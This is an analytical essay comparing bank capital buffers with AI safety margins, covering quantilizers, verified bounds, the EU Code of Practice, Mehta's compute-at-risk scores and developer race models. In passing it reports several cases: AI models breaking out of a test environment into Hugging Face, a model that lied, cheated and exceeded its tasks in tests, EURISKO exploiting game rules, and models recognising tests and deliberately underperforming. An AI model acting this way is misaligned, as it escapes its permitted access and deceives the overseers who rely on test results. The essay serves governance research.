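The announcement introduced the quantilizer, the best-known formal version of mild optimization. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the institute, designed it. Whoever builds one starts with a trusted set of actions, each weighted, for example, by how likely a person would be to take it. The system ranks the actions by expected value, keeps the top-ranked ones that make up a fraction q of the total weight, and picks one of those at random.

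The draw limits the harm the system can do, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. When the system discards everything outside the best tenth, the chance of each remaining action grows tenfold, and no action's chance can grow by more than that. In general:

Expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the trusted set ÷ q

If one trusted action in 10,000 causes an accident, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes an accident in at most one choice in 1,000. A system that always took the highest-scoring action might cause one every time. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected value.

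Best-of-N selection has a similar limit. Each of the N draws has the original chance of producing a given action, so the system can choose that action at most N times as often as a single draw from the trusted set would. Choosing the best of ten therefore allows the same tenfold increase in harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but the quantilizer gets a better result, 0.95 instead of 0.91.

That 0.95 comes from the formula 1 − q/2, which gives the quantilizer's expected result when value is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The last two columns of the next table subtract the largest harm the bound allows, measured in the same units as value.

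| q | Expected result | Limit on harm, relative to trusted set | Guaranteed result if trusted set's expected harm is 0.001 | Guaranteed result if it is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 time | 0.499 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 times | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 100 times | 0.895 | −0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1,000 times | −0.0005 | −9.0 |

Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the expected result by only 0.045 but makes the limit on harm ten times looser. If k is the expected harm of the trusted set, the guaranteed result is highest at q = √(2k), which is about 0.045 when k is 0.001 and 0.14 when k is 0.01.

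As with bank capital, the regulator has to choose without knowing the most important number. Choosing 0.14 when 0.045 was right lowers the guaranteed result by 0.03. The opposite mistake lowers it by 0.10, so in this example it is better to err toward the milder setting, 0.14. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in designing AI agents, asks how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk, and Taylor's bound gives no way to do either.

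### Where the bound fails

The bound applies only to harm that the trusted set rarely causes. Carey shows that it fails if the trusted actions have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms. Suppose half of the actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100, so that the average is zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose a harmful action every time. The only safe course in that case is to sample from the trusted set without favoring higher-scoring actions.

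Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games. They always did better than a system that fully maximized a faulty score, but only one quantilizer, on one task, did substantially better than plain imitation of human players. On the other two tasks, including the one to which the theory best applied, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These tests support milder optimization over maximization, but they are weak evidence that quantilizers improve on imitation.

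MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. A system that uses q = 0.1 for each of ten steps may carry out a particular sequence of steps up to 10 billion times as often as the trusted set would. The tenfold limit still applies to harm done by any single step, so the increase matters mainly for harm that takes several steps working together, such as a break-in to a computer network. Applying q once to complete ten-step plans would restore the tenfold limit, but the designer would need a trusted set of whole plans.

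### What milder optimization costs in a market

In some kinds of work, a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest. In drug research, for example, one candidate can be worth more than all the others together. The table compares evenly spread value with a heavy-tailed case in which one action in 100 has a value above 10, and one in 10,000 has a value above 100.

| q | Expected result, value spread evenly | Expected result, heavy-tailed value |
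|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 63 |

*The heavy-tailed column assumes that the chance of an action being worth more than x is 1/x².*

Raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the quantilizer's expected result by less than 5% in the first case and by 68% in the second, which is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, a system that picked the best of 10,000 actions would have an expected result of about 177, 28 times that of the quantilizer with q = 0.1.

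However, very high scores can also come from scoring errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a common safeguard that penalizes a system for straying from the original model. They proved that if large scoring errors are common enough, a system can reach an arbitrarily high score and still be no more useful than the original. The scoring models they tested did not seem to make such errors, but they warn that future ones might. A safety margin sacrifices a lot of value when the extreme scores are accurate and almost none when they are errors. A developer or inspector could find out which by checking a sample of the highest-scoring actions against their actual results.

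A small loss of performance can also be ruinous for a firm whose customers buy only the best offer. Suppose two companies bid for the same contracts, with value again spread evenly from 0 to 1. One uses q = 0.1, so its offers are worth between 0.9 and 1, while its rival uses q = 0.01 and makes offers worth between 0.99 and 1. The first company's average offer is worth less than 5% below its rival's, but it wins only 5% of the contracts, because nine in ten of its offers are worse than anything its rival proposes. Trading is similar, since a trader with a slightly better price can win the whole order.

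If both companies had to use q = 0.1, each would win half the contracts. A customer who took the better of two offers would get 0.967 on average, compared with 0.997 if both used 0.01. The social cost of the rule is therefore about 3% of the value of each contract, but a company that adopts the margin alone loses nearly all its business. This gap between private and social cost is much wider than in the example of two banks competing for one loan, which strengthens the case for requiring the margin of all competitors at once.

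### What an inspector could measure in a mild optimizer

An inspector could easily check how many candidates a system generates before choosing one, by reading N or q from the software's settings and comparing it with a sample of the system's logs. The trusted set is much harder to judge. A developer could first train a model hard to achieve high scores, then call its ordinary output the trusted set and draw from the best tenth. The reported q would be 0.1, but most of the optimization would have happened before the measurement. Banks did something similar when they moved assets into conduits and reported a capital ratio for what remained.

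An inspector could instead estimate the trusted set's harm directly. If 30,000 randomly chosen actions cause no accident, the inspector can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below one in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the system's own rate would then be below one in 100. This test requires the inspector to recognize accidents during the trial. That is realistic for a robot that drops things, but much less so for financial advice whose effects appear years later.

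It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer from a modern AI model. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, a writer who proposes a different kind of cautious AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem. For now, limiting N and choosing randomly among high-scoring answers are more practical ways to apply the idea.

### Staying inside verified bounds

A developer can limit where a system searches instead of how hard it searches. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and co-authors, proposes an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system avoids them. The system can then optimize without restriction within those limits. The safety margin is the distance the system keeps from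 the edge of the region the proof covers.

Consider a warehouse robot that must stop before it hits anything. Its stopping distance is:

Speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 2 meters per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a braking rate of 2 meters per second squared, the robot needs 2 meters to stop. If its sensors have a range of 2.5 meters, the proof would allow a speed of 2.3 meters per second. Keeping to 2 meters per second makes the robot 14% slower but leaves half a meter to spare, so it can still stop in time if its brakes are a third weaker than the model assumes.

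A proof holds only for the model it is based on, and a harder search is more likely to find the places where that model is wrong. Khattar and colleagues had their robot consider only movements that a verifier predicted to be safe. The verifier's estimates of objects' positions were typically off by 10 centimeters in each direction. As the number of candidate movements rose from 5 to 75, the number of decisions in which the robot broke a safety rule rose from 95 to 161. The verifier used simulation, not formal proof, but a proof based on the same wrong positions would have had the same weakness.

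The size of the margin should therefore depend on how many candidates the system searches through. Suppose the safety estimate for each candidate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, and the system tends to pick the candidate whose error makes it look safest. With five candidates, there is an 11% chance that at least one looks more than 20 centimeters safer than it is. With 75 candidates, the chance is 82%, and the margin would have to grow from 20 to 30 centimeters to bring it back to about 10%. Limiting the search can thus partly substitute for a wider margin, and vice versa.

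Where it applies, this margin is the easiest to inspect of those considered here. A computer can check the formal proof, and an inspector can use the system's logs to see how close it came to the limit and compare the model's assumptions with measurements, for example by testing the brakes. It is harder to establish that the list of unacceptable outcomes is complete. For example, the warehouse robot's proof covers collisions but not whether the robot blocks a fire exit.

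The approach also requires a model of the world accurate enough to support proofs, and nobody has one for how millions of people will respond to a chatbot's advice. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, that all combine firm guarantees against the worst events with probability estimates for other risks. The paper recommends the same combination for AI but acknowledges that the opacity of present systems makes firm guarantees difficult. Verified bounds are therefore a realistic requirement for robots, industrial controls and perhaps some trading systems, but general-purpose models need another kind of margin for now.

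### Safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice

European rules already use the term "safety margin" for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the 2025 Code of Practice, sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the Code must define risk tiers for each serious danger, based mainly on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

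The margin has to account for uncertainty about the danger, the tests and the safeguards. A model may become more capable after its assessment, testers may miss some of what it can do, and users may find ways around its safeguards.

For example, a company might decide that a model is too dangerous to sell once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. In the past, users have got its models to score up to 10 percentage points higher than its testers did, and the company expects better tools to add up to 8 points before the next assessment. It should then treat a test score of 32% as the limit. A model that scored 40% would stay off the market until the company had added safeguards, even though it had not reached 50% in any test.

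The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and gives no figure comparable to the 2.5% capital conservation buffer. Each company chooses its own tiers, tests and margin. This flexibility is sensible while the science is immature, but a company under commercial pressure could be too lenient in all three. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has published a template for such a framework that covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under their policies, several companies also measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards together.

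Even without a number for the margin, an inspector has evidence to examine. The company must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision, details the margin and states the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must include random samples from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the company generally must update the report at least every six months.

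The Code also requires companies to estimate when their models will pass the next risk tier. After a few years, the AI Office could compare those estimates with what happened, much as bank supervisors compare trading models with actual profits and losses. It could also compare each model's test results with what users later got it to do. If the gap was often 15 points, a company that set a margin of only 10 would have to justify it.

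### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers must meet the legal duties behind the Code whether or not they sign it. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, as well as harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

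The AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office can also demand access to a model and order a company to correct problems. These powers are stronger than those the Basel Committee has over banks, but they apply only in the EU market.

The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who guided the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code had urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's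 safety unit to 100 people. A reporting requirement achieves little if supervisors are slow to act on the reports, as the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank showed.

### Holding back a finished model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but canceled it in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at completing tasks without human help. In tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

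The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a better product for safety, even in a close race. It is weaker evidence of what a permanent margin would cost. OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and lost the sales it would have brought, but it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi Mowshowitz, "AI #195", November 2026), so customers waited perhaps a month or two for an improvement. A company that always had to stay a fixed distance below a danger level might fall behind permanently unless its rivals had to do the same.

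Canceling a model is also the most expensive way to apply a margin, because the company loses the whole product for narrowly missing a standard. The Code allows gentler steps, such as giving access only to vetted users at first and widening it as evidence accumulates. A company would then give up part of its revenue as a model approached the limit, much as a bank whose capital has fallen into its buffer gives up part of its dividends.

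OpenAI tested its own model against its own standard, so outsiders cannot tell how large a margin it applied. If the company had to record its threshold, tests and margin before testing began, an inspector could find out. The inspector would also need to see how the company used the model internally, since a model that is too risky to sell can still write code or run experiments for its developer.

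## Adapting the bank rules to AI developers

The EU's Code of Practice tells AI companies to keep a safety margin but lets each one choose its size. Bank regulators use formulas to set the margin each bank must keep, and a few researchers have proposed doing the same for AI. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes the most detailed formulas. They would apply to models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the models on sale and face less regulation. Mehta suggests a voluntary trial that governments could later turn into law.

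### Mehta's three measures

Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Autonomy runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. Reach also runs from 0 to 1, and compares the number of users and systems the model could affect with the number for the most widely deployed model. As with a bank's risk-weighted assets, a higher figure calls for a larger buffer, but this buffer consists of testing, audits and limits on use instead of equity.

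Mehta's example is Model X, a hypothetical research assistant for about 400 employees of a large developer. It can use many tools and work on long tasks, and some of the code it writes is used in production systems.

| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| ECAR | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

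The strictest tier starts at an ECAR of 5 × 10²⁵. Regulators would use the cautious estimate, which puts Model X in that tier. The estimates are far apart partly because the developer disclosed only some of the tools the model can use. If fuller disclosure lowered the cautious figures to 0.75 for autonomy and 0.20 for reach, ECAR would be 4.5 × 10²⁵ and Model X would leave the strictest tier. Incomplete disclosure can therefore subject a developer to stricter requirements.

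Cumulative red-team hours are the total time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for less if the tester depends on the developer or has only limited access to the model.

| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
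| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A top-tier model needs 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X falls well short. Its alignment robustness score is also too low, at 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75, because it stops behaving safely on long tasks. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

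The developer would have to isolate Model X from most of the network and keep its code out of production until an independent audit. The developer could not add users or tools in the meantime, and would have to arrange more independent testing. All the thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has yet tried the system on a real model.

### Gaming the measures

The developer could lower the score without making anything safer. Suppose it has Model X pass its code to a small model, which submits the code to the same production systems as before. If this reduces the cautious estimate of Model X's reach from 0.25 to 0.10, its ECAR falls to 2.6 × 10²⁵, about half the top-tier threshold. Banks used conduits in much the same way to lower their capital requirements without reducing their risk.

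A model's score can also fall because of what other companies do. If a rival introduces a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the cautious estimate of Model X's autonomy drops from 0.85 to 0.43, and its ECAR drops to 3.2 × 10²⁵. The safeguards on Model X would then loosen because another company had built something more dangerous. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, but a fixed scale would avoid this problem.

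The testing requirement leaves the developer a choice of how to make up the missing 412 weighted hours.

| Who does the extra testing | Weight of each hour | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 0.30 | 1,373 |
| Government institute with its present access | 0.40 | 1,030 |
| Outside contractors | 0.49 | 841 |
| Government institute with full access | 1.00 | 412 |

Ten employees could work 1,373 hours in about a month by repeating attacks that the model already resists. Mehta recognizes this and wants regulators to discount repeated tests, but judging which tests are new is harder than counting hours. The robustness score has a similar weakness, because a developer can train a model on tasks like those in the test.

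Mehta borrows several remedies from banking. Regulators would publish standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, which would work like the output floor. Developers would report their own scores next to the standard ones, and outside auditors could check both. These remedies would limit favorable estimates, but they would not stop a developer from dividing a task between two models. To prevent that, regulators need a rule about which models count as one system, as bank regulators had to decide which conduits belonged to a bank.

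### Large developers and sudden progress

Mehta would put the most important developers in a special tier modeled on the one for G-SIBs. A developer would enter the tier if its failure could do wide damage, for example because many businesses depend on its models. Its buffers would then reflect the whole company as well as each model. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls for a law that covers large developers as companies instead of particular models or uses. This approach would give developers less reason to split work between models.

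Such a tier would also fill a gap in financial regulation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) observes that no regime yet treats an AI provider as a critical supplier when many financial firms' AI agents run on its model. ARI, an American advocacy group, would go further by placing federal examiners permanently inside systemically important developers, as supervisors do at large banks. Examiners could see internal models that are never released to the public. But Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisors knew about problems there, so examiners also need the authority and willingness to stop risky activity quickly.

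Mehta's version of the countercyclical buffer would tighten all the requirements when AI capabilities are advancing unusually fast. The trigger is a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how quickly the combined ECAR of the largest developers is rising. The index is flawed because each developer's autonomy score is relative to the industry leader. If every developer's systems became twice as autonomous at the same time, their scores would not change. Only the index's other inputs, such as results on tests of dangerous capabilities, would reflect the surge.

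A government coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide to leave the buffers unchanged, as the Federal Reserve always has with its countercyclical buffer. Mehta also proposes an automatic rule for individual models, which seems more dependable. A model's safeguards could tighten immediately if it crossed a danger threshold announced in advance.

### Safety spending in proportion to risk

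Three years earlier, Vipra and Korinek (2023) made a simpler proposal in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They compare leading AI models with large banks because an error in one widely used model could halt an entire industry. Citing the Basel capital rules, they suggest that regulators could require developers to invest in safety research in proportion to their risks. They would also require developers to disclose test results and safety precautions, and to give researchers better access to models.

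Spending is easier to audit than safety, but it is only an input to safety. Suppose a developer with a research budget of $10 billion must spend 10% of it on safety. It already spends $600 million on making its models follow instructions, which helps both safety and sales. If it relabels that work as safety research, it needs only $400 million of new spending to reach the required $1 billion. A regulator would have to define safety research narrowly enough to prevent this without excluding useful work.

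A spending rule may also change what developers do with the rest of their money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. At first they spend 5% of their computing power on safety and 50% on making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

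| Required share for safety | Share developers choose for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% |

The safety requirement helps, but the developers offset some of the added safety by going faster. The last row probably exaggerates this response. In that row, the developers leave no computing power for customers, which costs them nothing in the model because they earn no revenue until the race ends. In a related calculation, Gan assumes safety research is more productive instead of requiring more of it, and the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

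Businesses that use a model may also respond to the rules. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), client firms invest less in safety when a rule makes the AI provider invest more. If a rule on the client firms is too strict, they may stop using the model, which reduces real output. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models minimum safety standards for a general-purpose developer and the specialists that adapt its model, and warns that weak standards can backfire. The developer might, for example, do less on safety because it knows the specialists must do more.

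### Rival models for regulation

Several proposals copy the institutions of financial regulation instead of the capital formulas. They most often copy FINRA, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under government supervision. Lawfare reports that Google proposed such a body for AI in June 2026 and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one in July. The US Treasury secretary reportedly helped develop a similar plan. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that a body like FINRA would let the industry write binding rules under government oversight.

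Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers to compare AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration to require technical tests of the most advanced models. Approval tests suit dangers that inspectors can find before release. Regulators could also use Mehta's buffers, which are more useful for dangers that grow once a model is in use or that build up across several companies.

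Critics object that heavy requirements would protect the companies that are already ahead. TNW's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* notes that the largest developers have the lawyers and security staff to get through certification, while startups and open-source developers do not. Mehta responds by proposing requirements proportional to a developer's capability and size. Mehta also warns that a government could use safety reports for surveillance or to punish a company it dislikes, a danger that bank regulation seldom presents. Mehta's paper proposes limits on how officials may use the data, court review, and an expiry date that forces legislators to renew the system.

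### What the margin costs and what it protects

Much of what banks pay for extra equity goes to someone else, such as the tax authority. When a developer cuts an AI model off from its production systems, nobody receives what the company loses. If the model saves each of its 400 users five hours a week and the restriction halves that, the company loses 1,000 hours of work every week. Admati and Hellwig hold that extra bank equity costs society almost nothing, but a regulator can't assume the same about a large safety margin on AI.

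Equity also offers a different kind of protection, because it absorbs a loss whatever the cause, even one that nobody had imagined. Testing hours only reduce the chance of failures that testers know how to look for, and limits on use contain only the damage that passes through the restricted channels. This seriously weakens the comparison, because the best historical evidence for bank capital is that it speeds recovery after a crisis, not that it prevents one.

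Regulators could require AI developers to hold financial capital against the harm their models might do. Auditors could check this capital. It would help compensate the victims of a data leak or a faulty product, but it could not reverse the release of a dangerous pathogen.

### What an auditor can check

A bank's equity equals its assets minus its debts, so an auditor can check each item against contracts and market prices. Mehta acknowledges that no such equation exists for AI capability or safety. Investors and lenders also price a bank's risk every day, but Mehta sees no similar signal for an AI developer's risk.

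Bank risk weights are also estimates, and regulators have found them useful despite their errors, but they affect only half of the capital ratio. The other half is equity, which German banks still had when they understated the risk of their loans. Researchers could also compare the banks' estimates with thousands of actual defaults. For AI, both the danger and the buffer are estimates, and there is no record of catastrophes to compare them with. Regulators can collect data on smaller failures, such as a model exceeding its permissions, but they would have to assume that these failures help predict larger ones.

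Banks also have the leverage ratio as a backstop in case the risk weights are wrong. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a threshold based on training compute alone. A regulator can estimate compute from chips and electricity, and a company can't reduce it by describing a model as less autonomous. But compute is a crude measure, because a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers can have similar abilities.

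Mehta considers the objection that the framework could give false assurance by making guesses look like measurements. The paper's answer is to test the numbers through exercises in which one team attacks a developer's systems and another responds. That is a good reason to run a trial. Until the trial produces results, a poor score should be enough to restrict a model, but no model should be called safe because of a good score alone.

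### Speed and the lack of a rescuer

Banks usually get up to a year's notice before a countercyclical buffer rises. If the computing power behind AI doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it would quadruple during a full year's notice. In Gan's main scenario, the race takes 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A regulator who reviewed developers once a year could miss that period entirely.

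Even current bank rules for models assume more stability than AI offers. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) explains that banks normally validate a model once and then review it periodically, which does not work well for systems whose behavior changes with their surroundings. Mehta would set the measurement period to match the pace of AI progress, from weeks to a few quarters. This would make the rule more responsive but leave officials less time to think and developers less time to comply.

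In a bank panic, a central bank can lend and a government can guarantee deposits. No institution could mount a similar rescue once a misaligned AI system had spread. This difference weakens the comparison with banks, but it strengthens the case for a rule because developers would need larger margins and earlier action. It also makes shutdown plans more important. Mehta would require developers to prepare these plans in advance, much as large banks must write "living wills" that explain how they could be closed safely.

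### Systems that recognize tests

An AI system, unlike a loan, may behave differently when a supervisor examines it. Danielsson and Uthemann describe EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could move faster. The organizers changed the rules after each of its three victories and eventually told its creator not to come back. The program searched for whatever the rules allowed, which required no intent to cheat, and a more capable system can search for loopholes in a safety rule in the same way.

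Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that regulators could test financial firms' AI on standard tasks. They expect firms to optimize for those tasks, so they recommend keeping the design of the tests somewhat vague. Vague tests are harder to game, but an honest company would also find it harder to know whether it complies.

Vagueness helps less if the model can tell it is being tested. Mehta cites research finding that advanced models can sometimes recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it, so regulators can't assume that test results carry over to ordinary use.

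Mehta's robustness score could be misleading. Suppose a model behaves safely 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 70% of the time when it doesn't.

| | In tests | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of cases in which the model suspects a test | 95% | 10% |
| Share of cases in which it behaves safely | 94% | 73% |

The model would easily pass a minimum of 0.75, even though its ordinary behavior falls short. Inspectors could instead score a random sample of the model's real work, much as a regulator might use a bank's daily averages rather than its figures on one reporting date. The sample would show common faults but might not include a situation where a rare, very harmful one could occur, so inspectors would still need realistic tests.

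### Slowing down alone or together

Developers that delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious rivals, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. According to Thomas, when Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee in 2026, it said that making "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense while competitors pressed ahead.

In Gan's model, three developers compete for a commercial prize that an early finisher is more likely to win, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. The race lasts 18 months when each developer acts alone. A common rule that maximized their joint value would lengthen it to 69 months.

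| | All three race | One follows the rule alone | All three follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 57% | 6% |
| Restrained developer's chance of the prize | 33% | 1% | 33% |
| Its expected value | 0.48 | 0.38 | 1.59 |
| Expected value of each rival | 0.48 | 1.01 | 1.59 |

*The last three rows are worked out from Gan's formulas. A value of 1 is what a surviving developer is worth without the prize, and the prize adds 3.*

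The developer that slows down alone reduces risk by only 27% as much as the common rule would. It ends up worse off than if it had kept racing, and its rivals' expected value doubles. Setting aside the gain in safety, the delay lowers each developer's value by 12% if all of them slow down, but a developer that slows down alone loses 54%.

In this model, most of what a developer gains from speed is a transfer from its rivals. Arriving a month earlier raises a developer's expected value by 2.75%, and 2.5 percentage points of that come from better odds of winning a prize that someone would win anyway. This partly restores the comparison with banks, because a company that complains about lost business is again overstating the loss to society. But Gan leaves out customers, who would wait more than four extra years for the most capable systems, so a regulator can't use the model to judge whether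 69 months is too long.

The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario rather than from data. If the chance is 25%, the best common rule lengthens the race to about 48 months and raises each developer's value by about 19%. Developers would still gain from the rule, but they would have much less reason to push for it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5% to 10%.

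Competitors can sometimes restrain themselves without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Both race if the risk is low, but neither wants to race far ahead of safety research if the risk is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A rule or a public agreement could be most useful in this middle range, because it gives both firms a reason to expect restraint.

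The level of risk that firms tolerate in this model can be alarming. Suppose racing at full speed makes profits grow by 20% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can. Two evenly matched firms then prefer racing together to slowing down together unless racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above 10%:

(1 − 0.5) × 20% = 10%

AI developers accept so much risk because they count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. That harm is the reason for a rule, as it is with banks.

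Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This supports Mehta's decision to start with internal models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development if necessary.

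### Developers outside the rule

A rule that covers most developers may achieve much less than one that covers them all. If two of Gan's three developers followed the common rule and the third kept its old speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 39%, so covering two thirds of the industry would bring only half the benefit. The outsider would have a 96% chance of winning the prize. With such a lead, it might decide to slow down, but if there were two outsiders, they would still be racing each other.

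The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, avoids this problem because it doesn't limit speed. The companies promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but face no penalties if they break these promises. Gan concludes that the accord could reduce risk through better safety work but would not slow the race.

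Foreign developers are harder to cover. Koonin (2026) argues that limits on AI development are fundamentally harder to verify than limits on earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how deterring violations of an agreement between two countries depends on the time available to respond. Verified safety research lengthens that time. In banking, by contrast, other countries can later reverse most of what a country gains by exceeding the agreed risk limits for a few months.

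Mehta hopes that an agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would cover enough of the industry to discourage evasion, and proposes export controls against countries that stay out. Control over advanced chips could give governments the kind of power over AI developers that control over access to New York and London gave them over foreign banks before the 1988 accord. That power would last only as long as the developers can't get enough chips elsewhere.
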